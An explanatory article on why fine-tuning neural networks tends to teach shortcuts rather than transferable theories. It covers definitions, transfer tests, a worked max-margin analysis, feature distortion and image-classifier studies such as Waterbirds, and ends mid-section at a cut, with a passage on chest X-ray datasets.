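# Why fine-tuning a neural network on one task tends to teach it shortcuts rather than transferable theories

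## Shortcuts, theories and how to tell them apart

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Engineers use it to fit a general model to a particular task, which the fine-tuned model usually does far better than the original. It is less clear what the model has learned, since it often scores near the maximum on that task and near chance on a closely related one. A common explanation is shortcut learning, in which the model learns cues that happen to predict the right answers in the training data rather than the rules that produced the data.

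Towers of toy blocks give a simple example. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues fine-tuned a vision language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. They used 10,000 pictures of small towers whose top block sat off centre. When asked whether new towers of this kind would stand, the model was right 94 or 97 percent of the time, depending on the training method. They also asked it how far sideways to move a loose block on the floor beside a tower to bring it to the tower's centre. It scored about −0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 20. It did better, 10.6 or 12.2, when the block to be moved was the top one, as in its training pictures, so some of what it learned had carried over. But all these questions depend on the horizontal distance between a block and the middle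 of the tower, so they are nearly the same question to anyone who knows why towers fall.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training comes first and uses a broad set of examples to set the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how an input becomes an output. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less, which the tower experiment used. Each original weight matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, A and B, which together form a low-rank adapter. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx in place of W₀x. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as pre-training left it. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in the language model GPT-3,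 full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers and an adapter of rank 4 about 98,000. Hu and colleagues found that adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning on ordinary benchmarks. Those results leave open whether full fine-tuning would transfer better than such a small addition, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the correct output supplied with each example. If x is the input, y the supplied answer and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that answer, training minimises −log π(y | x), averaged over the examples. In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model generates its own answers y and a reward function scores them. In the tower experiment, the model generated sixteen answers per picture. Each answer's advantage A was the difference between its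 reward and the mean reward of the sixteen, divided by the standard deviation of the sixteen rewards. In simplified form, training then minimises −A log π(y | x), which makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) single out two differences between the methods: RL trains on the model's own answers while SFT uses fixed answers from outside the model, and RL also lowers the probability of bad answers.

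### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". A decision rule here is any relation between inputs and answers, regardless of the mechanism that computes it.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange such rules in nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training set. Only some of those also pass an in-distribution test, which uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. Only some of the rules that pass that test also pass a transfer test, where conditions have changed but the intended rule still gives the right answer. A shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the transfer test.

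They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched category. The table compares the rule it learned with others it might have learned.

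| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | Changed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" at any white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a list of training pictures | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by the corner | passes | passes | fails if the shapes move |
| Count white pixels (stars are bigger) | passes | passes | fails if the sizes vary |
| Go by the shape | passes | passes | passes |

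Shape is the stable feature in this example because its relation to the right answer holds in every setting of interest. Nothing in the training pictures identifies it as stable, though, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that people decide which solution is intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this part of a more formal definition. The task determines which features are relevant, a correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation. If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the water in the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's plumage the spurious one.

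So whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the trainer wanted. This is less of a problem for towers than for stars and moons, because physics determines which towers fall regardless of the trainer's intent, and a rule that ignores the physics will get some towers wrong.

Animals and students take shortcuts too. The horse Clever Hans seemed to understand spoken questions, but he was reading the questioners' faces and failed when he could not see a face. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a colleague's story about rats that seemed to run a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. Students who learn a chapter by rote can do very well on a multiple-choice exam but badly on an essay question.

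### Intuitive theories

The block-moving model seems to lack what cognitive scientists call an intuitive theory, which is a person's everyday, mostly unspoken grasp of a domain such as physical objects or other people's minds. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* as a set of entities and the abstract principles that relate them, with a causal structure like that of a scientific theory. Infants have the beginnings of one for objects at about two months. They expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths, hold together and not pass through one another.

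For fine-tuning, the important property of a theory is how many questions it can be used to answer. Lake and colleagues favour the idea that people run a rough mental simulation of a scene, much as the physics software in a video game does, although they note that psychologists have not agreed on an account. Someone who can simulate a tower of blocks can say whether it will fall and which way, and can also say, without fresh practice, what would happen if somebody took a block out, bumped the table, glued two blocks together or swapped the wood for lead. A system that only recognises patterns may need new features or new training for each of these questions.

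Their example of such a system is PhysNet, a network that Facebook researchers trained on between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to predict whether towers of two to four cubes would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and could generalise from towers of two and three cubes to towers of four, but it predicted only whether a tower would fall. Lake and colleagues make the same point with Frostbite, an old Atari game about building an igloo. A person who has learned to play it can switch at once to getting the lowest possible score or dying as quickly as possible, while a network trained to maximise the score would need retraining for either.

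A theory is a compact set of rules about the variables that produce the data, that can be used to answer many different questions about them. It doesn't have to be accurate physics, and people's mental simulations are also approximate and leave a lot out. If training on stability had taught the VLM a theory of towers, it should have been able to move the block with almost no further training.

One objection to holding networks to this standard is that people bring years of experience to any new task. Lake and colleagues agree, and part of their own argument is that human learners never start from scratch. The objection is weaker for fine-tuned models than for PhysNet or the Atari network, because pre-training has given fine-tuned models a great deal of earlier experience too, though not of handling blocks.

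### Memorising, forgetting and wrong formats

A low score on a transfer test can have causes other than a shortcut.

The model may have memorised its training examples. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples. A model that could only do this would fail on new examples that follow the same rules, while a model using a shortcut would succeed. Chu and colleagues test for memorisation by changing the rules of the task after training. A model using a shortcut would fail that test too, so distinguishing the two also requires the score on new examples under the old rules.

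Memorisation can also keep a network relying on a shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) give the hypothetical example of photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A network can classify most of them correctly from the background. It can then memorise the exceptions using details peculiar to each picture, which leaves no training error to push it towards looking at the animal. In a simple simulation of this set-up, their model did go on to learn the equivalent of the animal when the data contained no such details. They compare the memorised exceptions to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that kept Earth-centred astronomy in agreement with observations.

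Forgetting is the loss of a skill the model had before. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it as a drop in scores on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count the questions a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. They correct for guessing, since two models guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would show this change on a quarter of them with no knowledge lost. They found low to moderate forgetting in most of the current training methods they examined, less than older studies would suggest. Distinguishing forgetting from a failure to transfer requires testing the original model on the second task too, because a model can't forget a task it could never do.

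A fine-tuned model can also score badly because of the format of its answer or the wording of the instructions. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained one model by RL to reply with two numbers, how far to move a block sideways and how far up, and then asked it for the sideways number alone. It tended to keep giving two, and scored 5.4 out of 20. Counting only replies in the permitted format, it scored 12.8, so the format accounted for about half of the shortfall. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that answer a question about American presidents and then continue into code, which makes the answer hard to extract. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of SFT's apparent failure to generalise to training on one fixed wording of the instructions. When the wording varied during training, the models coped with instructions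 they had not seen. Relying on one wording is itself a shortcut, but it concerns the prompt and is weak evidence about whether the model has grasped the subject.

### The tests

The simplest test uses new examples of the trained task, such as 10,000 more towers. It detects pure memorisation but can't distinguish a shortcut from a theory, because a network that learned either one would pass. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score equally well. They model this advice on the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule for interpreting animal behaviour.

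A changed-surface test alters how the input looks but keeps the question the same. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues replaced their computer-generated towers with photographs of real wooden ones. Chu and colleagues trained a model on black playing cards and tested it on red ones.

A more demanding test is to pose a new question that the same rule would answer, as when the model that judged towers had to move blocks. In the card game of Chu and colleagues, the model must combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, but the arithmetic is the same. *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025) reports both sorts of test. It finds that fine-tuning on intuitive physics or causal reasoning improved performance in the trained domain, but that the improvement did not carry over robustly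 to pictures of a different kind or to tasks in other domains. Failure in other domains is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a model could have a good theory of falling blocks and still be poor at some other kind of reasoning.

The choice of transfer tests also matters. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should have a clear change of conditions and a well-defined intended solution, and should be hard for most current models. Choosing hard tests makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it also means that published transfer tests will include more failures than a random sample of possible tests would.

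Researchers can also record a model's internal activity as it processes an input and train a simple classifier to read some quantity from it, such as how far the top block is off centre. If this works, the quantity is decodable. When a model fails, this rules out the explanation that the information never got in, but it does not show that the model uses the information. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that many different descriptions of the world may be decodable from the same activity, and the classifier's success does not show which of them the model uses to answer. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could decode a tower's stability from their model before any fine-tuning, when it was still poor at judging stability, probably because a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to show whether the tower is stable.

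Finally, one can train the model briefly on a second task and observe how it learns. Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a model on many small artificial datasets, each consistent with some theory, and examine its predictions for other inputs. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the ones the model tends to learn reveal its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. If that bias matches the theory, the model should give the same answer for two inputs that are equivalent under the theory, and usually different answers for two that are not. A simpler test measures how fast the model learns. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took an older VLM that they had trained to move blocks, trained it for a few steps on stability, and found that it learned faster than a copy without the first training. A head start like this means that the first task taught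 the model something useful for the second, even if the model fails the second task before training on it. It might have learned part of a theory, or only how to locate the top block more accurately.

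## Why training picks the shortcut: a worked example

In the pictures of stars and moons, location and shape predicted the category equally well, so the training data did not favour shape. Networks also learn shortcuts when the stable feature is the better predictor. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the stable feature gives the right answer every time and the shortcut only nine times in ten. Ordinary training still produced a model that depended mostly on the shortcut, and the model is simple enough that we can work out why by hand.

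### The task

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has to predict y from 300 numbers:

x = [Bz, y, δ], with B = 10

The first number is ten times the shortcut z, which equals the label y in 90 percent of the training examples and −y in the other 10 percent. The second number is y itself, a perfect stable feature. The remaining 298 numbers, δ, are random noise unrelated to the label. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a total f(x), and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. It could be right every time by putting all its weight on the second number.

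Puli and colleagues trained this model on 1,000 examples, and it got all of them right. They then reversed the shortcut, so that z equalled y in only 10 percent of the test examples. Accuracy was under 40 percent, worse than chance, and even 50,000 passes through the training data did not raise it above 50 percent. On new examples, the model was right about 90 percent of the time when the shortcut held and about 30 percent of the time when it failed. Its accuracy on new examples drawn like the training ones would therefore be roughly 84 percent, which could look good to someone who didn't know that 100 percent was possible.

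About 100 training examples were exceptions, where z had the opposite sign to y. The model also classified these correctly, but it got most new exceptions wrong. Puli and colleagues conclude that it had used the noise to fit the training exceptions.

This model had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so its shortcut can't be caused by overparameterisation (having more weights than training examples), which researchers often blame for shortcuts. Puli and colleagues saw the same dependence on the shortcut when they penalised large weights, and again when they used a neural network instead of a linear model.

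### Why training favours large margins

The margin of an example is y·f(x). It is positive when the model is right, and its size is a measure of how far the model is from changing its answer. Puli and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which for one example is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x)))

This loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Even after the model gets every example right, larger weights still reduce the loss a little more, so training continues.

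As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to account for nearly all of the remaining loss. An example with a margin of 5 has a loss of about 0.0067, and one with a margin of 10 has a loss about 150 times smaller. Further training mostly adjusts the weights to help the examples with small margins. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 where this process leads when some linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly. The weights come to point in the same direction as the maximum-margin solution, which is the answer to this problem:

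minimise ‖w‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The choice between two rules that satisfy the condition depends only on the size of the weights they need. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so it has the advantage of needing a weight only a tenth the size to have the same effect on the total.

The shortcut gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, but the weights on the noise can correct these errors. Suppose these weights are γ times the sum of y·δ over the k exceptions. This adds γ times the dot product of an exception's noise with itself to that exception's margin. The dot product is a sum of about 300 squares averaging 1 each, so it is close to d, the number of input values. For any other example, the products of unrelated noise values are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel, so the margin changes only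 by something on the order of γ√(kd). The noise weights can therefore raise the margins of the exceptions a great deal while barely changing the others.

Theorem 1 of Puli and colleagues makes this precise. Let n be the number of training examples, and let w_z and w_y be the maximum-margin weights on the shortcut and the stable feature. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

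then Bw_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). In words, the model depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions are rare, there is plenty of noise for each exception and the shortcut's values are large enough. It then does no better than chance on new exceptions. A corollary confirms that this can happen with fewer weights than examples. The experiment itself is at the edge of the theorem's conditions, since about a tenth of its examples were exceptions and the theorem requires fewer.

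Something similar seems to happen in neural networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affect a network's accuracy on the exceptions in its training data but have very little effect on the other examples. The network does badly on new exceptions.

### A hand calculation

A rough calculation shows how lopsided the result can be. Let b be the stable feature's contribution to the margin of an ordinary example, and a the shortcut's contribution, with a + b = 1. For an exception, the shortcut's contribution is negative, so the two features together give b − a. The noise has to supply the remaining 1 − b + a to bring the margin to 1.

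Each contribution has a cost in squared weights. The stable feature costs b². The shortcut costs a²/B², because its values are B times as large. Supplying the missing amount from noise takes γ = (1 − b + a)/d, and the squared noise weights then add up to γ²kd. The total to minimise is

b² + a²/B² + (1 − b + a)²·k/d

Since a + b = 1, the noise has to supply 2a, and the minimum is at

a = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/d)

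With B = 10, d = 300 and 10 exceptions, a is about 0.87 and b about 0.13. The squared norm of the weights is then about 0.125, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. The maximum-margin criterion therefore favours the mixture, although the stable feature alone would classify every possible example correctly.

The calculation is approximate because it ignores how the noise weights affect other examples. With k exceptions, this effect is about √(k/d) times the effect on the exceptions themselves, or 18 percent for 10 exceptions and 58 percent for 100. The formula therefore can't be relied on to predict the results of the experiment by Puli and colleagues.

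Without noise, the exceptions would need b − a ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that fit every example with the required margin would be b = 1 and a = 0. Maximum-margin training would then use only the stable feature. This agrees with the simulation by Bayat and colleagues, in which a model learned the stable feature once the data contained no details it could use to memorise exceptions.

### Equal margins as a remedy

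Puli and colleagues propose training the model to have the same margin on every example. Using the shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions, so a loss that discourages unequal margins also discourages the shortcut. Their Theorem 2 covers the linear task with fewer weights than examples. If a linear model has exactly the same margin b on every training example, then with probability 1 its weight on the stable feature is b and all its other weights are zero. Equal margins impose one equation per example, so there are more equations than weights, and only the stable feature satisfies them all.

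They tried four loss functions that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One of them, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to f(x)². They tested all four on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and online comments, and measured accuracy on whichever group of examples each model handled worst. Ordinary training scored 70.8, 72.8 and 60.1 percent on the three datasets. The new losses scored between 75.9 and 80.5 percent on the first, 79.4 and 82.8 on the second, and 67.8 and 69.9 on the third. Even with the new losses, the models got about a fifth to a third of the worst group wrong. On the celebrity photographs, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

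The proof holds only under narrow conditions. It requires a stable feature that determines the label exactly, and some of the online comments have no such feature because their labels are ambiguous. When a network has more weights than examples, as nearly all modern networks do, many different models have equal margins, and the theorem no longer singles out the stable one.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also show that a shortcut can survive when training does not maximise margins. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, with large clusters where the shortcut holds and small ones where it fails. Under squared-error loss, if the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the size of the trained model's weight on a cluster's direction is

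πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from the origin and σ² the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1, large clusters with 45 percent of the data each and small ones with 5 percent each. If σ² is 1, the weight for a large cluster is 6.5 times the weight for a small one. If σ² is 0.001, the two are almost equal. Lim and colleagues prove that a very strong spectral-decoupling penalty gives the same relative weights as squared error, so it leaves this bias in place.

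The two results are compatible. In Puli and colleagues' task, one input exactly equals the label, so a model can have equal margins on every example. No linear model can do this on Lim and colleagues' scattered clusters. Most real data are probably more like those clusters, which may be why equal-margin training helped on the photographs without removing the problem.

### Which feature the model learns first

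One older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple relations, such as linear ones, before complicated ones. It can't explain this example, because both features are linear. Puli and colleagues add that it describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later.

Gradient starvation may explain this. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and an example's gradient is tiny once its margin is large. A feature that the network learns quickly can make most margins large, which leaves little gradient for learning anything else. In the linear task, if all the weights start at zero, the shortcut's contribution grows 80 times as fast as the stable feature's in the first step. The shortcut's larger values alone would make it 100 times as fast, but its errors on a tenth of the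 examples reduce this to 80. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from the exceptions, which the network can fit using the noise.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed gradient starvation in 2021, but their derivation relies on an assumption about the data that the linear task violates. Puli and colleagues therefore consider the maximum-margin argument a better explanation of their result. The two explanations are generally compatible, since gradient starvation describes the path training takes and the maximum-margin argument describes the solution it ends at.

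### What pre-training adds

In the linear task, the shortcut's advantage came from the number B, which the experimenters chose. In a pre-trained network, much of the shortcut's advantage comes from pre-training, which makes some input features far easier to extract than others.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which the core feature was right 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent, then amplified the shortcut's signal by a factor of 64. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and adding layers increased this bias. In a version with pictures, the two features were the colours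 of a circle and a square. An image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably.

Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues mixed the two features and added no separate noise, so a linear model had nothing it could use to memorise exceptions.

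In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues applied a similar idea to fine-tuning. They expected that which of two features a model uses would depend on how extractable each one is after pre-training and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut. They measured this evidence as the share of examples in which the shortcut is present and the stable feature is absent. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect the feature from the model's representations and calculated how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone who had those representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately takes few bits.

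The first experiment used a small network without pre-training and 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. When the stable feature was whether the number 1 appeared, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors even if only 0.1 percent of the examples contradicted the shortcut. When the stable feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, detecting it took about 400,000 bits, compared with fewer than 400 for the shortcut. The network then kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

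Next they fine-tuned pre-trained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the stable feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and a shortcut was whether the sentence began with a particular word such as "often". Across 20 pairs of features, the more extractable the stable feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to learn to use it. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the stable feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models used it even if the fine-tuning data contained no counterexamples.

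The formula from the hand calculation gives the same pattern if B is how easy the shortcut is to extract relative to the stable feature, and k is the evidence against the shortcut. d is 300 throughout the table.

| Relative extractability of the shortcut (B) | Exceptions (k) | Shortcut's contribution (a) | Stable feature's contribution (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
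| 1 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This is only an analogy, because extractability in bits is not a scale factor. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Testing for a cause would require changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and seeing whether that changed which feature the model used.

The models could learn either feature alone, but an easy feature could keep them from learning a hard one. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not have the desired effect if the needed feature is not extractable enough beforehand. More pre-training can help. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that the language model RoBERTa came to prefer linguistic features over superficial ones, but only after pre-training on abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models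 is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that RL fine-tuning also favors features that are easier to extract.

Good pre-training offers little protection against a shortcut that is easy enough. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training picture, using the same position and colour for every picture in a category. A network trained from scratch on these pictures scored 15.6 percent on unaltered ones, compared with 94 percent for the same network trained on normal pictures. Chance was 10 percent, since there were ten categories. Wu and colleagues then took a network already trained on the normal pictures and fine-tuned it on the altered ones, and it too came to rely on the pixel. It started with a working method for recognising the objects, but fine-tuning did not reward keeping it.

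### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs when no shortcut is present. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) call the cause "feature distortion" in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They study the common practice of attaching a new output layer to a pre-trained network and then training all the layers together.

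Suppose the right output is 3x₁ + 4x₂ and pre-training has produced the feature h = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. This feature is perfect, because the right output is always 5h. The new output layer multiplies h by a number v that starts at zero. Every fine-tuning example happens to have x₂ = 0.

If training changes only v, v rises to 5 and the model is right for all inputs. If training also changes the feature, the 0.6 grows along with v, and training stops once their product is 3. With very small training steps, v ends at about 1.68 and the 0.6 at about 1.78. The 0.8 doesn't change, because x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data, so its weight has no effect on the loss. The model now computes 3x₁ + 1.34x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data perfectly but gives x₂ only about a third of its correct weight, even though the pre-trained feature had represented x₂ correctly.

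Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If test inputs vary in directions that the training inputs do not, full fine-tuning can't reduce the test error below a minimum that depends on how far the output layer starts from its ideal value. When the pre-trained features are good enough, this minimum stays above zero throughout training, so stopping early can't eliminate the error.

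In experiments with image networks, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy on new pictures like the training ones, against 82.9 percent for training the output layer alone. On pictures from changed conditions, full fine-tuning did worse, with 59.3 percent against 66.2 percent. Training the output layer first and then the whole network gave 85.7 and 68.9 percent, as one would expect if a badly placed output layer causes the damage. Measurements of the networks' features support the theory less strongly. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction.

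The theorem does not directly cover the VLM that judged towers. That model answered in text through its existing output layer, and its training changed only a low-rank adapter. Both differences might reduce distortion, but they could also limit how far the model's features can adapt. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds a trade-off between this adaptability and robustness to shortcuts. In that study of fine-tuned image networks, earlier layers contributed to shortcut learning mainly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mainly by losing the core feature.

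### Beyond linear models

The theorems of Puli, Lim, Kumar and their colleagues are all about linear models, although each group found similar behaviour in neural networks. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers have extended the general result about margins to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by some power of that constant. This shows that training such a network tends towards large margins, but not that the shortcut produces them with smaller weights than the stable feature does, which Puli and colleagues prove only for their linear task.

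Other proofs treat a nonlinear network as approximately linear in its weights. This approximation, the neural tangent kernel, works best for very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Hermann and colleagues use it to prove that availability biases a two-layer nonlinear network when the two features are equally predictive. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses it to show that a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature early in training. We can learn little from either proof about fine-tuning that changes the internal features, as in the distortion example.

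*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) follows how features develop in a two-layer nonlinear network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each training step from a small random batch of examples. The right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule no linear model can express, but the data also contain a linear shortcut. The paper proves that the shortcut competes with the real rule and eventually suppresses it.

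*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models parts of a network as competing strategies and finds that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, whereas the randomness of small batches favours core features. But small batches are not enough by themselves to prevent shortcuts. Wu and colleagues trained most of their networks on batches of 128 pictures, and those networks still learned to rely on the pixel.

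## Image classifiers that read the background

Much of the early evidence that fine-tuned networks take shortcuts came from image classifiers, mostly between 2018 and 2022. Later work has confirmed the shortcuts but revised the explanation. Networks that rely on the background have often learned to recognise the object as well. Researchers also now dispute the well-known claim that these networks rely on texture rather than shape.

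### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background matches the bird in 95 percent of the training pictures.

| Training pictures | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
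| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

The fine-tuned network was ResNet-50, a widely used image network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, it averaged 97.3 percent but scored only 60.0 percent in the worst of the four groups. A rule that used only the background would average 95 percent and score zero in both mismatched groups. The high average is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises birds, though the 60 percent suggests that it does to some extent.

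As in the linear task, the network fitted all the training exceptions and then failed on many new ones. Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent this by stopping training early. Average accuracy stayed at 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7 percent, close to what the background alone would give. The model in Bayat and colleagues' simulation relied on the stable feature when it could not memorise the exceptions, but this network misclassified them, which added little to its average loss because they were so few. Early stopping helped only when Sagawa and colleagues also changed the objective to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0 percent. This method requires someone to label the background of every training picture.

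The size of the gap depends on the training set-up. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports 51.0 percent in the worst group when only the last layer is fitted to features from a deliberately simple set-up, compared with a published figure of 72.6 percent.

### Retraining the last layer

A low score on mismatched pictures could mean that the network never learned what water birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds and measured accuracy on the group of pictures it classified worst.

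| Matching backgrounds in training | Test pictures with backgrounds | Test pictures on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched picture in fine-tuning could tell the birds apart once the background was gone.

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups, and left the earlier layers unchanged. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent, because the background is a useful cue when it matches 95 percent of the time.

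They also found that the network's score for a picture is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. If a duck adds 2 points towards "water bird" and a forest adds 3 towards "land bird", the network will call a duck in a forest a land bird, but it will classify the same duck correctly on a grey background. The network represents the stable feature, the bird, but the forest outweighs it, as in the linear model.

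The bird features may come more from pre-training than from fine-tuning, because ImageNet has dozens of bird categories. If so, fine-tuning mainly determined how much weight to give features the network already had, and retraining the last layer would help less on a task where pre-training had not produced suitable features.

Networks can sometimes learn features they don't use even without pre-training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the digit and scored zero on mismatched pairs. A new classifier fitted to their features could still identify the bottom image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but did much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit was wrong in 1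 percent of the training pictures, the new classifier could identify the photographs too.

Later studies found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within Waterbirds' minority group, and most of the methods it compared lost accuracy there. A similar change to a dataset of coloured digits substantially reduced the accuracy of last-layer retraining. The method also needs balanced pictures, so someone must already have identified the shortcut.

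### Chest X-rays

The X-ray datasets of the COVID-19 pandemic contained unintended shortcuts. Researchers often took their COVID-19 images from one source and their comparison images from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In many studies the comparison patients were children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average.

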